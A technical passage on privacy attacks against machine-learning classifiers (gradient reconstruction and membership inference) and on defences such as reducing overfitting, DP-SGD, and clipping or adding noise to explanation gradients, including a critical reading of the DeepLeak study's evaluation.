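Some of the best-known reconstructions of private data use parameter gradients from distributed training. These gradients can contain the training record almost directly. For the record (0.8, 1.3) with label 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first row of A is about (−0.642, −1.043), which is the record multiplied by −0.803. Anyone who sees this gradient learns the ratio between the two input values. If the first layer had a constant term, the gradient for that term would be −0.803, and dividing the row's gradient by it would give the record exactly. Reconstruction is harder when a gradient averages several records, because the attacker has to separate them.

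A caller of the package can't recover a training record in this way, because input gradients describe the trained network at an input the caller chose. Oksuz and colleagues exclude these attacks from their review because the gradient the attacks use is exchanged during training and isn't an explanation.

### Reducing overfitting

Membership inference depends largely on how differently a classifier behaves on training and test data, so an owner can start by reducing that difference. Shokri and colleagues found that their attacks grew more accurate the longer a network trained on the same records. More training data, earlier stopping and penalties on large weights tend to help. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is less dependable. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it can increase leakage, because the network may also memorise the altered copies and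 an attacker can test for them.

None of these measures gives a guarantee, and a few records can be badly exposed even when the average gap is small. The owner knows which records were in the training set, so they can run the attacks on the model before release. The test needs many records that were not in the training set. With 1,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false positive, so a single unusual record can change the result.

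### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's contribution to the parameter gradient at every training step and adds random noise to the total. Two numbers state the strength of the guarantee. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For any membership attack,

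true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members, plus δ.

The differential privacy guarantee covers labels, logits and input gradients. Oksuz and colleagues explain that anything computed only from a differentially private model inherits its protection, so adding backward calls to the package can't weaken it. The guarantee doesn't cover the inputs that customers send later, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

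Strong guarantees usually reduce accuracy, and researchers often settle for a large ε. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), a study of leakage from 15 explanation methods, used DP-SGD with ε between 8 and 10 as a comparison, which lowered the usefulness of the classifiers by 2.5% to 10%. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula above sets no limit for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack's success on saliency maps still fell from 5.24% of members to 0.32% on CIFAR-10, but this was measured against only one attack, and the guarantee does not ensure it.

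Huang and colleagues report a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy when differential privacy is applied only while adapting a pretrained model to new data. This greatly weakened their attacks, and accuracy stayed high. It doesn't protect the data used for pretraining, so an owner can follow this approach if the sensitive records are used only for adaptation.

### Clipping and adding noise to gradients

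An owner who can't retrain the model can alter the gradients before returning them. Ben Hmida and colleagues do this to saliency maps by limiting large values, setting small ones to zero and then adding random noise. When an explanation method has its own settings, they adjust those instead. They search for the combination that leaks least to their own attack while keeping the explanation useful.

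Clipping reduces the difference in gradient size. If the example server limits every entry to between −1 and 1, the loss gradient at (0.8, 1.3) changes from about (−2.81, 1.61) to (−1, 1), while the one at (1, 1) stays at (−0.332, 0.190). The first gradient was about 8.5 times as long as the second and is now 3.7 times as long. Clipping also changes the first gradient's direction, which matters to anyone using it to measure robustness.

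The paper claims that these measures cut leakage, measured as the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lose at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But the reductions in its individual results range from about 54% to 100%. For saliency maps on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 5.24% to 0.06%. For Integrated Gradients on traffic signs, it fell from 43.52% to 15.88%, which is still a serious leak.

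The claim about usefulness is weaker than it sounds because Ben Hmida and colleagues measure only sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They count lower sensitivity as better, so a server that returned zeros for every input would get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't show whether the altered map still identifies the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

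The attack used to test the defence also had unusual advantages. Its shadow model trained on some of the target's own training records. Its examples of non-members came from a different distribution, so the attack may have partly learned to tell two sources of images apart. When members and non-members came from the same distribution, it identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, where the shadow model shared no training records with the target, it identified 0.93% to 8.95%. The reported results were also the best of 20 runs. These choices make the original leak look larger and may exaggerate how much of it the defence removed.

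Adding noise has the same weakness here as against copying, since a caller can repeat a query and average the replies. Oksuz and colleagues point out that researchers often test such defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Clipping fails for backward calls, because a caller can divide v by 100 to keep the reply under the limit, then multiply the reply by 100.

Protecting the gradients achieves little if the same reply includes logits, which reveal the model's confidence directly. Likewise, Oksuz and colleagues report that when MemGuard disguised the probabilities, the attack by Liu, Wu and colleagues still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 because the explanations were unprotected. An owner who relies on altering replies has to alter every output that leaks information about the training data, and even then label-only attacks remain possible.
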